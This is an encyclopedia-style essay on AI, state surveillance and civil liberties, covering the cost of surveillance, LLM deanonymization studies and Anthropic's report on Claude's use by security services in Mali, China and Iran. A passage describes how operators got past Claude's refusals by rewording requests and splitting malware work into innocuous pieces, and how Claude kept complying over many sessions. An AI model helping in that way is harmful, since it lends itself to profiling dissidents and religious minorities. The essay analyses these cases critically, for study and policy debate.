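# AI, state power and civil liberties, and the charge that AI safety serves elites

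## Civil liberties, state power and the two arguments

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a single consultant, probably working from Bamako, used the company's AI model Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks.

Civil liberties are individuals' protections against the state, such as privacy, free speech, assembly and due process (fair procedure before the state punishes anyone). Constitutions and statutes set out many of them, but how well they hold in practice also depends on what a government can do to people and how many others must help it. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects both, and lawyers, political critics and AI researchers disagree about the consequences. Some fear what governments will do with AI.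 Others distrust programmes that aim to make AI safe or secure, because they think these programmes give governments new power or protect the people who own the technology.

Two arguments underlie these worries. Argument A concerns governments as users of AI:

1. Civil liberties depend partly on surveillance and coercion being costly and needing many people.
2. AI lowers both the cost and the number of people.
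3. Existing checks, such as courts, legislatures and a free press, do not make up for the loss.
4. Therefore AI puts civil liberties at risk.

Argument B concerns the people who would control AI:

1. Safety and security programmes give states or firms new powers over AI.
2. The holders of those powers can misuse them, or use them to protect their own position.
3. Therefore the programmes are part of the problem.

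Many critics accept both arguments, but the two support different responses to a proposed rule. Argument A is a reason to put new limits on government agencies, while anyone who accepts Argument B has reason to distrust whoever offers to write limits for AI in general.

### What AI changes

Developers train an AI model on a very large body of examples rather than writing its rules by hand. A language model such as Claude takes instructions in ordinary language and replies in text. It can translate, summarise, sort documents and write software, and when connected to other programs it can work through a long task with little supervision. Other kinds of model recognise faces, voices or number plates. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models, and training one takes so much computing power ("compute") that few organisations can afford it.

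Surveillance requires a lot of this kind of work. Somebody has to read the intercepted messages, translate them, match a phone number to a name and write the report. Microphones and cameras never removed that labour, so a government that collected more than its analysts could read gained little from the surplus.

A state that can watch people cannot necessarily make them obey. Coercive capacity is a state's ability to make people comply, by force or the threat of it, and it has traditionally required police officers, soldiers, jailers and clerks. Premise 2 of Argument A therefore combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that AI makes it cheaper to find and follow people, and there are already documented cases of this. The second is that AI could replace the people who carry out orders. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes the state illegitimately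 and relies on AI instead of human supporters. The second claim mostly concerns systems that do not yet exist.

### Cost as a protection

Two opinions in the US Supreme Court case *US v. Jones* (2012) contain well-known statements of the idea behind premise 1. Federal agents had attached a GPS device to the car of Antoine Jones, a suspected drug trafficker, and tracked it for four weeks. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. The majority based its decision on the physical act of attaching the device. Justice Alito, writing for four justices, preferred a different ground. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Four weeks of constant observation would have required a large team of agents and several vehicles,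 and only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense.

Justice Sotomayor also argued that cheap, secret tracking escapes two ordinary checks on abusive policing: "limited police resources and community hostility", a phrase she took from an earlier case. The second check depends on people noticing the surveillance, not on its cost. Neighbours can complain about officers parked outside a house for a month, but not about a device they haven't noticed.

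These were separate opinions, not the Court's holding. The majority answered that its earlier cases suggested police may lawfully watch a car on public roads, even with a large team. If that is lawful, it is not obvious why a cheaper method that gives police the same facts should be a violation.

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, drew on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who argued that practical obstacles work as "structural" rights, which people rely on as they rely on law even though nobody enacted them. They estimated that following one suspect covertly on foot takes about five agents at a combined $250 an hour, which forces the police to choose whom to follow. On this view, when a technology removes such an obstacle, the law should replace it. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that a new location-tracking method violates people's expectation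 of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less.

This reply seems right about who benefits when surveillance is expensive. A rich government could always afford to follow its most prominent opponent. The expense protected everyone else, because no police chief would have assigned a team to follow them. It also protected criminals, whether or not an investigation was justified, so cost is a poor substitute for law even where it limits surveillance.

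Premise 3 is the most open to dispute, because checks sometimes catch up. Alito recalled that after the Court extended the Fourth Amendment to electronic eavesdropping in 1967, Congress promptly passed a comprehensive wiretapping statute. He also noted that by 2012 Congress and most states had passed no law on police GPS tracking. The premise therefore has to be about whether particular legislatures and courts act before a new practice becomes routine, rather than about a general weakness of law.

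### Lawful capacity and unchecked power

Argument A does not imply that every gain in a government's abilities is a loss for its citizens. A state that cannot collect taxes, investigate murders or enforce court judgments cannot protect anyone's liberties, including against private violence. If a tax office uses a language model to find forged invoices, and the taxpayer can see the evidence and appeal, the state becomes more capable without obviously reducing anyone's liberty.

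State capacity is legitimate, rather than unchecked power, when the law defines it in advance, someone outside the agency can review its use, and the person it is used on can contest it. *Jones* shows that the same device can fall into either category. The agents' warrant required them to install the tracker within ten days and in the District of Columbia, but they installed it after the deadline and outside the District. Had they kept to the warrant's terms, the same four weeks of tracking would very probably have counted as ordinary police work. Sotomayor worried about the executive having a tool so open to misuse without oversight from another branch of government. In Mali, according to Anthropic, a warrant requirement was removed at the operator's request from the component that writes dossiers on individual phone numbers.

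Legality alone is not a sufficient test, since a compliant legislature can authorise almost anything. The third term, concentration of power, therefore means a shift of control over others to fewer people, with fewer bodies able to stop them. Both parts of the definition matter. If an agency acquires a powerful system while a court gains the authority and staff to inspect that system, the agency has grown stronger, but power has become little or no more concentrated in this sense.

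State power also differs from corporate power. A state can arrest, imprison and tax people, and they cannot opt out of its authority. A company has none of those powers in law, though it can refuse service, dismiss workers, set the terms on which others use its product and keep very detailed records about its customers. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restrains the government but does not stop a private firm from collecting what its customers agree to hand over. Those records can add to state power if the government obtains them. Sotomayor doubted the older rule that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they give to third parties such as phone companies, because people now give away so much of this information in daily life.

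Both arguments also bear on Anthropic's usage rules. The company forbids the use of its models for non-consensual surveillance and bans accounts that break the rule. So a private company now sets some of the limits on what a security service can do, though no voter chose it for that task. This may please a reader worried about Argument A and alarm one worried about Argument B.

### Safety, security and ethics

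Argument B is about "safety and security programmes", a term people use for quite different activities. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes AI safety in the narrow sense as work on what happens once AI systems are capable enough to rival humanity for control, and on how to keep such systems from pursuing goals that clash with human ones. Much of this work is technical. Its established subjects include unintended side effects, badly specified rewards and the supervision of systems whose behaviour is hard to check, according to Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They also distinguish delegation from loss of control. People who hand decisions to AI still have control if they can take the decisions back, and humanity would be permanently disempowered only if it had no realistic way to regain control.

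Häggström, a mathematician who sympathizes with the safety side, says AI ethics deals with issues raised by present-day systems: bias and its effect on social justice, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use. He calls the difference between AI ethics and AI safety mostly one of emphasis.

The boundary has moved since safety researchers took up political risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a safety textbook, divides the field's concerns into misuse by humans, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and systemic risks. It lists concentration of power among the systemic risks and names AI-enabled surveillance as a possible route to authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people. Argument A is therefore now partly a safety argument. Below, "the AI safety agenda" means the research, rules and institutions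 that aim to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control.

An AI security programme restricts, monitors or protects AI systems, chips and data centres for national-security reasons, such as keeping them from a rival state or from terrorists. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, calls people who talk about AI in national-security terms "warriors". It grants that some of them have genuine concerns, and adds that a technology critical to defence can usually escape oversight and limits on profit more easily.

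Once these meanings are separated, premise 1 of Argument B is true of some programmes and false of others. A government office gains authority over others if it licenses the training of frontier models or can see what every large data centre is running, but a research group that studies why a model deceives its users does not. Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because it requires only that the holders *can* misuse their powers, as tax inspectors and fire marshals also can. To reach the conclusion, a critic must add that the programme creates more danger than it removes, or more than some other way of dealing with the same danger would. Much of the dispute over AI safety is about this comparison, which the argument leaves unstated.

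### Four groups and their elites

Civil-liberties lawyers start from the individual facing the police or an intelligence service. Bankston and Soltani take this approach, and much of the group's vocabulary comes from the concurring opinions in *Jones*. These writers seldom speak of an elite. They worry about officials who can choose a target without first persuading a judge, and care little whether those officials are rich or well connected. Their usual remedy is a warrant, a statute or a court.

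Critics on the left make the class critique, which claims that ideas about AI safety reflect and serve the interests of an elite: the people who own, invest in or manage AI companies. The essay on the three factions describes a "tech elite" with enormous power to shape the conversation, and reports the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's view that fears of AI wiping out humanity are really fears of uncontrolled capitalism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a related attack, tracing both AI safety and its most enthusiastic opponents to one family of futurist movements. Häggström, who summarises their case, thinks it unfair in several respects, but concedes that the heads of the leading laboratories profess safety while racing ahead. Supporters of the class critique tend to want more regulation of companies, and the three-factions essay proposes a publicly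 run AI project as a counterweight to them.

Libertarian and technology-industry critics emphasise different dangers. *The Surveillance State, Now at Bargain-Basement Prices*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, fully accepts the cost premise of Argument A and expects governments to buy ever more cheap surveillance "unless new legal barriers intervene". Häggström's "accelerationists", among whom he counts the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, mainly fear that excessive caution and regulation will slow AI down. For both kinds of critic, the elite is made up of regulators, the experts who advise them, and any large firm that helps to write the rules and then profits from them. The left shares the worry about such firms, which is known as regulatory capture. The three-factions essay warns that rules favoured by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's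 Mark Zuckerberg would be expensive to comply with and would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups. Some of the industry critics have money in those start-ups, but that financial interest does not show that their argument is wrong.

Governance researchers study the laws, institutions and technical controls that could keep advanced AI accountable, and many of them work in or close to the AI safety field. They define an elite as a small group that nobody can stop, and whether its members are capitalists or civil servants matters less to them. A president's inner circle or the senior staff of one AI company would qualify if it had sole use of AI capabilities that nobody else could match or inspect.

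The head of a frontier AI company can therefore appear in all four accounts. A left critic sees him as an owner, and a libertarian sees him as an incumbent with connections at the regulator. A civil-liberties lawyer becomes interested when his company hands customer records to the police, and a governance researcher wants to know who could overrule him. The four also disagree about remedies. If a law required his company to get a government licence before training its next model, the governance researcher might see it as a check on his power, while the libertarian might think it benefits him.

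## How AI lowers the cost of watching a population

Premise 2 of Argument A includes the claim that AI makes it cheaper to find and follow people. Phone companies, banks and camera operators already hold records of where people go, whom they call and what they buy. To use these records, a government must collect them, match them to one person, infer what that person has not disclosed, rank people by how much they interest the state, and then act. Language models have greatly reduced the human work of matching, inferring and ranking, but have done much less to reduce the work of collecting records and acting on them.

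### Collecting records and matching them to a person

Surveillance used to require officers to watch people and technicians to listen to their conversations. Sensors and databases took over most of that work before language models existed. New York's police combine feeds from more than 18,000 cameras with number-plate readers and criminal-justice databases, according to a 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq. US agencies also buy location and browsing data from brokers, according to *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* (Bang and Gallagher, 2026). Agencies have often collected more than their staff could read. The US Treasury's financial-crimes unit receives roughly four million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to the *Complex Systems* podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with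 Garrison Lovely*. Language models add little to the collection of data, but they let agencies use what their staff had no time to read.

Matching records is hard when they have no names attached. An investigator who wanted to know who was behind a pseudonym had to read the posts, note clues such as an old employer or a home town, and search for someone who fitted them. Software could do this only with structured data. In the best-known case, researchers matched anonymised Netflix film ratings to public profiles on IMDb.

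Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the work an investigator does to identify the person behind anonymous posts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, and had a model remove names, links and handles. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person from a summary of their posts. It identified 226 of the 338 (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

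In a larger experiment, the researchers looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model summarised what each person had revealed. Software converted each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and picked the 100 nearest accounts for each profile. Another model selected the most likely match or none, and a more capable one checked the selection and gave it a confidence score. When the researchers set the cut-off so that 99% of the answers were right, this method found 45.1% of the people. An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. The numerical search alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from using models to compare the candidates, much as an investigator would.

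People who put a LinkedIn address on their forum profile are not hiding, and Lermen and colleagues concede that they are probably easier to find than the average user. They also point out that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. In their view, the main change is that finding someone now costs less, and Argument A depends on that change.

Some models can identify a writer without searching the web. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that a 2020 machine-learning conference had never published. It gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. That figure was 69% for people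 who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum within a year, and 2% for people with no recent activity there.

This pattern suggests that the models recognise people whose writing was in their training data. Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviews by people whose names it rated as unknown, and 76% of those by the people it rated most familiar. Users can also judge which answers to trust from its confidence scores. On recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time when its confidence was at least 25%. Defences did not help much. No model refused more than 2% of requests, and when another model rewrote the Reddit comments to disguise their style, the success rate of the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from 16.8% to 10.4%.

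Police with a court order can often make a platform hand over an account holder's details, so some governments have little need to infer them from what the person writes. Inference is useful when the platform is abroad or when no judge would sign the order. It doesn't work on people who write little in public, who are probably the majority.

### Inferring what nobody disclosed

Analysts used to infer a person's politics or health by reading a file, so they did it only for people who already had one. The data needed for such inferences is now much more widely available. Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, told Bang and Gallagher that location data alone can point to a person's political beliefs, illnesses and meetings with a lawyer or reporter.

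In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), researchers gave six models the posts and pictures of invented social-media users and asked them to infer 12 private attributes of each user. The models were faster and more accurate than human judges. An invented profile may contain clearer clues than a real one, since somebody built it around the answers. The researchers also used two other models to grade the results.

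*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reports that only one earlier project had tested on real posts, and that privacy concerns kept its data from the public. The researchers therefore collected and labelled a new set of Reddit posts to test a defence against models that infer personal attributes from text. The defence cut the accuracy of open-source models to below 5%. Only part of the method works against closed commercial models, and the paper claims that it reduces their accuracy substantially but not to near zero. The weaker result matters more for surveillance because an agency can choose its model.

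Messages can reveal private facts without stating them. *InferPriv* (2026) tests AI assistants that know personal details about their users and write routine messages for them. Across five models, recipients could infer a sensitive trait from the messages an average of 16.8 percentage points more often than the messages stated one. Instructions to protect privacy reduced both rates, but in one set of runs recipients could still infer a trait 21% to 25% of the time even though no message stated one. An intelligence agency required to delete sensitive words from the messages it stores would therefore still be able to infer many of the sensitive facts.

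### Ranking people and acting on the result

Somebody then has to decide who deserves attention. Analysts have done this by reading, or agencies have written cheap but crude rules that score people on, say, certain journeys or purchases. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, found that simple rules determined who was detained in Xinjiang, even though the cameras feeding the system were advanced.

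A language model can combine a social-media post, a location record and a payment, and write a paragraph on why someone deserves a closer look. According to the Mondaq commentary, it can do this for thousands of people an hour, and a reviewing officer might find its apparent reasoning persuasive. This lowers the cost of surveillance, but it is also dangerous because the paragraph will be just as fluent when the inference is wrong.

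Acting against people has changed least. A model can draft a summons, and software can freeze a bank account or refuse a permit without an official leaving their desk, but arresting someone still takes officers, a vehicle and a cell. Officers can do more, though, when they don't have to spend time finding people. Sania and colleagues describe, for example, how police detained 141 Moscow residents over protests after the metro's facial-recognition system identified them.

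### A worked cost estimate

This example uses illustrative assumptions, not published estimates. Suppose a government wants to review the records of 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States. If analysts spent one hour on each person at $50 an hour, the review would cost $16.5 billion and occupy 165,000 full-time analysts for a year.

Now suppose a language model does the reading. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The model processes 100,000 tokens of records per person at $2 per million tokens, which costs 20 cents, and produces a 2,000-token report at $10 per million, which costs 2 cents. For the whole population:

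330,000,000 × ($0.20 + $0.02) ≈ $73 million

That is less than a two-hundredth of what the analysts would cost, and the comparison understates the analysts' cost, because each person's records come to about 75,000 words, which would take five hours to read at 250 words a minute. Under the rule of thumb that Bankston and Soltani proposed for location tracking, a tenfold fall in cost is enough to violate people's expectation of privacy.

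The estimate leaves out most of what a real programme would have to pay for. The government would need to obtain the records, match them to the right people, and employ staff to check the results and act on them. The reports also go out of date, and repeating the exercise every day would cost about $26.5 billion a year. Searching also costs more than reading. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each attempt, so 330 million attempts would cost between $330 million and $1.3 billion.

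Video is far more expensive to process than text. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that processing footage from all of America's 100 million CCTV cameras would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumed one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. He suggested that the cost could be trivial by 2030, assuming that the price of a given level of AI ability keeps falling tenfold each year.

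Patel argues that much of this surveillance is already legal in the United States and that agencies have lacked only the manpower to do it. The arithmetic broadly supports him, but money was perhaps not the main obstacle. The United States spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence, so it could have afforded $16.5 billion. Recruiting 165,000 analysts, vetting them and keeping them all quiet would have been much harder.

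### False alarms

Making reading cheaper does not make the results accurate. Suppose, again for illustration, that the government is looking for 3,000 people among the 330 million. Its system flags 99% of those 3,000 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets (3,000) | 2,970 | 30 |
| Everyone else (329,997,000) | about 3.3 million | about 326.7 million |

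Only about 1 flag in 1,100 is right, although the system sounds excellent. The reason is that targets are so rare. If a share *p* of the population are targets, and the system flags a share *d* of them and a share *f* of everyone else, then the share of flags that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is 1 in 110,000, so the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about nine in a million.

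A system that can decline to answer gives more accurate answers but misses more people. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find about 9% of those matches with 90% of its answers right. This estimate is shaky because it implies a false-alarm rate of about one in a million, and they tested the method on only 5,000 profiles without a match, far too few to reveal errors that rare. Identity is also easier to establish than intention, because an investigator can confirm who owns an account but can't look up whether someone will commit an attack next year.

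A government that cares about accuracy has to check each flag. An hour of an analyst's time on each would cost about $165 million, more than twice the cost of the reading, and an hour will often not be enough to clear someone. Following every flagged person around the clock for a week would cost about $139 billion at Bankston and Soltani's figure of $250 an hour for a covert team on foot, ruling it out. The government is therefore short of manpower again at this stage, and must either shorten the list or act on flags it has not checked, which can harm innocent people. According to the Mondaq commentary, Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent half a year in jail because software falsely matched her to the suspect in a distant bank fraud.

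A government that wants to intimidate people hardly faces this problem. If the aim is to keep people away from demonstrations, a police visit to an innocent family works about as well as a visit to an organiser, because the neighbours cannot tell the difference. The government can visit as many of the 3.3 million as it has officers for and ignore the rest. Accuracy still has some value to it, though. If punishment falls more or less at random, obeying no longer keeps people safe, so they have less reason to obey.

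### Chilling effects

Intimidation depends on people changing their behaviour when they think someone may be watching. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up something lawful for that reason.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) used Wikipedia traffic to test whether people read less about sensitive topics after learning of government surveillance. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor, about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Penney picked 48 English-language articles on topics that the Department of Homeland Security listed under terrorism in its guide to monitoring social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "eco-terrorism". He also recruited 415 people online to rate how sensitive the topics were. The articles had more than 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. He analysed the monthly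 counts as an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend before an event with those after it. Views fell by nearly 30% after the disclosures, and by more for topics that people considered especially private, according to a summary by his research group, Citizen Lab (2016).

The study measured what people did rather than what they said they would do, which is rare in this field. But the disclosures were front-page news, so Penney could not compare readers who knew about the surveillance with readers who did not. Terrorist attacks also increase traffic to these articles, and the Boston Marathon bombing took place two months before the disclosures, so part of the fall in views may reflect fading interest in the bombing. The larger drop for sensitive topics is harder to explain this way. Page views also do not show how many people were reading, and Penney did not choose the articles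 at random.

In an experiment published as *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed about 250 American internet users an invented Facebook post about US air strikes on Islamic State and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. She had first reminded some of them, chosen at random, that the government might be monitoring what they did online. The reminder made people less willing to speak up when they believed most others disagreed with them, mainly if they also thought such surveillance was justified. Because the reminder was assigned at random, coincidental news events can't explain the effect. However, the participants only said what they would do about a fictional post, and the effect appeared in only part of a small sample, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

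Neither study involved AI. In 2013 NSA analysts could have read only a tiny part of what the agency collected, but Wikipedia readers still seem to have stayed away. People can therefore fear much more surveillance than a government is able to carry out. Using AI to read the collected material cheaply would make that fear better founded, though nobody has yet shown that it would make the effect larger.

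### Surveillance before AI

Anyone who argues that cost protected privacy has to explain why it did not prevent one of the best-known surveillance programmes of the twentieth century, which East Germany ran without AI. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 and around 180,000 informers, in a country of some 16 million. It opened mail, tapped telephones and kept files on millions of people.

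Roughly one East German resident in 60 took part in the Stasi's surveillance, and an American agency with the same proportion of full-time staff would employ about 1.8 million people. Few governments have been willing to support a system that large. The Stasi therefore shows that a state can watch a whole population without AI, though it may still be true that very few would. Informers also did things that no one can do by reading files, such as joining a dissident group and setting its members against one another.

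COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert programme against domestic political groups from 1956 to 1971, chose specific targets, which was cheaper than watching the whole population. Agents infiltrated groups including the Communist Party, civil-rights organisations and the Black Panther Party, forged letters and spread rumours. In 1964 the bureau sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as an invitation to kill himself. FBI headquarters approved about 2,400 operations, or three a week. The cost of surveillance did not protect the people the bureau had decided to pursue, many of whom were neither violent nor famous. The programme ended after burglars broke into an FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971 and sent the files to newspapers.

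The expense of surveillance gave more protection to someone who went to a single meeting in 1965 and never went back. Under COINTELPRO, an agent had to decide that such a person was worth the effort of watching. A model that goes through everyone's records makes that decision unnecessary, which is the change premise 2 describes.

Repression can also grow without the most capable models. Sania and colleagues compared six state and police systems, from American number-plate cameras to the platform in Xinjiang, and found that the systems' authoritarian effects did not depend on advanced AI. They put more weight on how officials had linked the databases and whether anyone enforced the safeguards.

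## Documented uses of AI by security services

Security services have used language models to read information about people and to write surveillance software. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report details cases of both. It covers operations that the company detected and cut off between December 2025 and August 2026. Its surveillance cases involve Mali, China, Iran and firms that sell surveillance to governments. The operators used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not the more powerful Fable and Mythos models.

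### Mali: one consultant in place of an engineering team

The consultant who built Mali's phone-surveillance platform, Lakana 360, used Claude to design the software but did not use it to read the intercepted messages. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. An intelligence officer can enter any phone number and receive a written dossier. The software can also recognise one person's voice across several SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match individuals to the national biometric register.

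Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records, and Anthropic reports that the consultant designed the platform to get round this requirement. The dossier component requires a warrant only if someone switches that control on, and it keeps data indefinitely. A competent team could also have written software without a warrant check, but it would have included more people who might have refused or told a journalist.

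Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the platform kept running. It operates on computers in Mali and writes its dossiers with a language model installed there, so it does not need a connection to Anthropic. The ban ended only Claude's help with design and engineering. In *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that some other operators moved to open-source models, which anyone can download and run, once the company's safeguards got in their way. An AI company can therefore obstruct people who are using its model to build a surveillance system, but it can do little to stop a finished system that runs on another model.

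Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures, journalists and activists. Anthropic does not connect any particular arrest to Lakana 360.

### China: analysts, police and a recruiter

In China, operators used Claude mainly for reading and writing. Anthropic links one group of accounts to the state bodies that manage religious affairs. A single operator ran four streams of work at once, giving Claude material in several languages and having it fill in Chinese templates. The subjects included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. Each template covered the person's scandals and *zhuāshǒu*, or "grab handles", meaning facts officials could use as leverage. Anthropic says the unit,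 which once had many teams of analysts, now produces thousands of investigations a month from one office.

Three other accounts supported what Chinese officials call "stability maintenance", the suppression of unrest and dissent. A municipal cyber-police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A police-academy student used it to produce guidance that named 10 private citizens for "control". The proposed measures included stopping people from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for coercive questioning, and monitoring their movements and messages. Anthropic does not say whether any officer acted on the guidance.

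The third account belonged to a local state security bureau that wrote daily briefings on dissidents abroad. Its staff asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. They also wrote a manual for colleagues, including a prompt that told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The manual is better evidence of routine use than any single report, because it was meant to let others repeat the work.

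One operator used Claude in place of a linguist and an analyst to recruit informers in Syria. The operator, who spoke no Arabic, wanted them to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. (The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people whose homeland, Xinjiang, is under Chinese rule.) The operator copied conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, and Claude picked out people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, because Chinese police could threaten those relatives. Claude then drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived.

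### Iran: two units and one case-management system

Anthropic banned 16 accounts that it traced to two units working for Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. The units shared no code or staff, but both fed a central case-management system called Arman. A person's file in Arman holds their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social-media accounts, and has a tab labelled "action".

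One unit had seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces, and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to build a web interface for Arman and to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it named 39 accounts belonging to the opposition and Iranians abroad. The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude to build its tools, including software to identify the people behind messaging accounts, a fake page for collecting national identity numbers, and a Firefox extension that looked like a prayer-times utility and harvested the identities of social-media users.

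The figure of 6,388 comes from the unit itself, and a security office has reasons to exaggerate its output to its superiors. Even if the figure is correct, it does not show how many people the unit would have profiled without Claude.

### What Claude refused

Claude refused many requests in these cases, usually when the wording made the purpose obvious. It refused the Iranian units when they openly asked for profiles or propaganda, and it refused to help the recruiter in Syria conduct covert interrogation or create fake identities on a large scale. It also refused nine of ten direct and plainly malicious requests from another Iranian operator, who built malware and fake login pages to use against people in Iran.

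Users often got past Claude's refusals by rewording their requests. Claude refused the police-academy student's first request, for a weekly stability-maintenance report, but wrote the guidance naming 10 citizens after the student tried again. The malware builder broke the work into small pieces that looked like ordinary web development, and Claude then refused less consistently. The safeguards also let through many of the Iranian units' requests for surveillance software. Anthropic says that in one of the three stability-maintenance operations, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

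A request to profile a dissident has an obvious purpose, but much of the code in a surveillance system looks like code for something harmless. A hospital or a secret police force could use the same web page to display a case file. To tell the two uses apart, the AI company has to look at the whole project, including who is asking and what the other requests were for, which in practice means monitoring its customers more closely.

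### How far to trust Anthropic's account

The report shows little about how common these practices are. Anthropic can investigate only the use of its own products, and it says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Agencies that use other companies' models or run their own do not appear, and neither would an agency that uses Claude under a contract that permits the work. Readers therefore can't infer from the prominence of China and Iran whether their services use AI more than those of other countries.

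Outsiders cannot inspect the accounts either. The company has high confidence that the two Iranian units are linked to security agencies, but low confidence that the recruiter in Syria was a contractor rather than a state officer. News coverage adds little independent support. For example, PressAfrik's *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l'utilisation de l'IA Claude par les services de renseignement* (2026) mostly translates the company's account of Lakana 360 into French.

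In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a company that sells surveillance tools. The operator had used Claude to sort social-media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning, about 25 posts at a time. Some outside corroboration comes from the journalism network Forbidden Stories, which described a similar S2T product in 2023 after finding a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. But the operation was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages of the product against real targets.

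A bigger weakness is that Anthropic's report doesn't compare these results with work done without AI. Anthropic reports that one office now does the work of many teams, but gives no figures for the teams' size or output. The quality of the investigations could also have fallen. Some details are also imprecise. The report's summary gives the number of posts the Iranian unit analysed as "hundreds of thousands", while the case itself gives 155,216.

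The company has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant, so its success stories warrant caution. It has less reason to invent failures, such as the student's second attempt or the platform that survived the ban. The report is therefore good evidence that security staff use these models in daily work and can get past their safeguards, but it does not measure how much surveillance has grown as a result.

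Klein told Sabin that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The Chinese and Iranian cases support this view, since those governments were pursuing Uyghurs, Falun Gong and exiled opponents long before language models existed. It fits Mali less well, because Lakana 360 collects data from every mobile network in the country, including data on people no analyst had considered worth watching. Surveillance can also do more harm without a change in targets, if officials pursue more of the people already on their lists.

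### Protest and facial recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used data on facial recognition in China to test whether surveillance technology helps a government suppress protest, something individual cases cannot show. They combined a database of local unrest with government purchasing records, which included 28,023 public-security contracts with AI firms. They then compared prefectures, the administrative level below the province, from quarter to quarter.

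They first asked whether police buy more facial recognition after unrest. In simplified form, their model was:

Purchases next quarter = *β* × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + local conditions

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, such as a rich city's larger budget, and the quarter effect removes changes that affect the whole country at once. The coefficient *β* measures how purchases change after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a unit based on how much a quantity typically varies, purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

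A local economic shock, for example, could still have caused both the protests and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked only at unrest that they could predict from the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people at home, but it is unlikely to affect police software purchases months later in any other way. This method gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38. Both estimates point in the same direction, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

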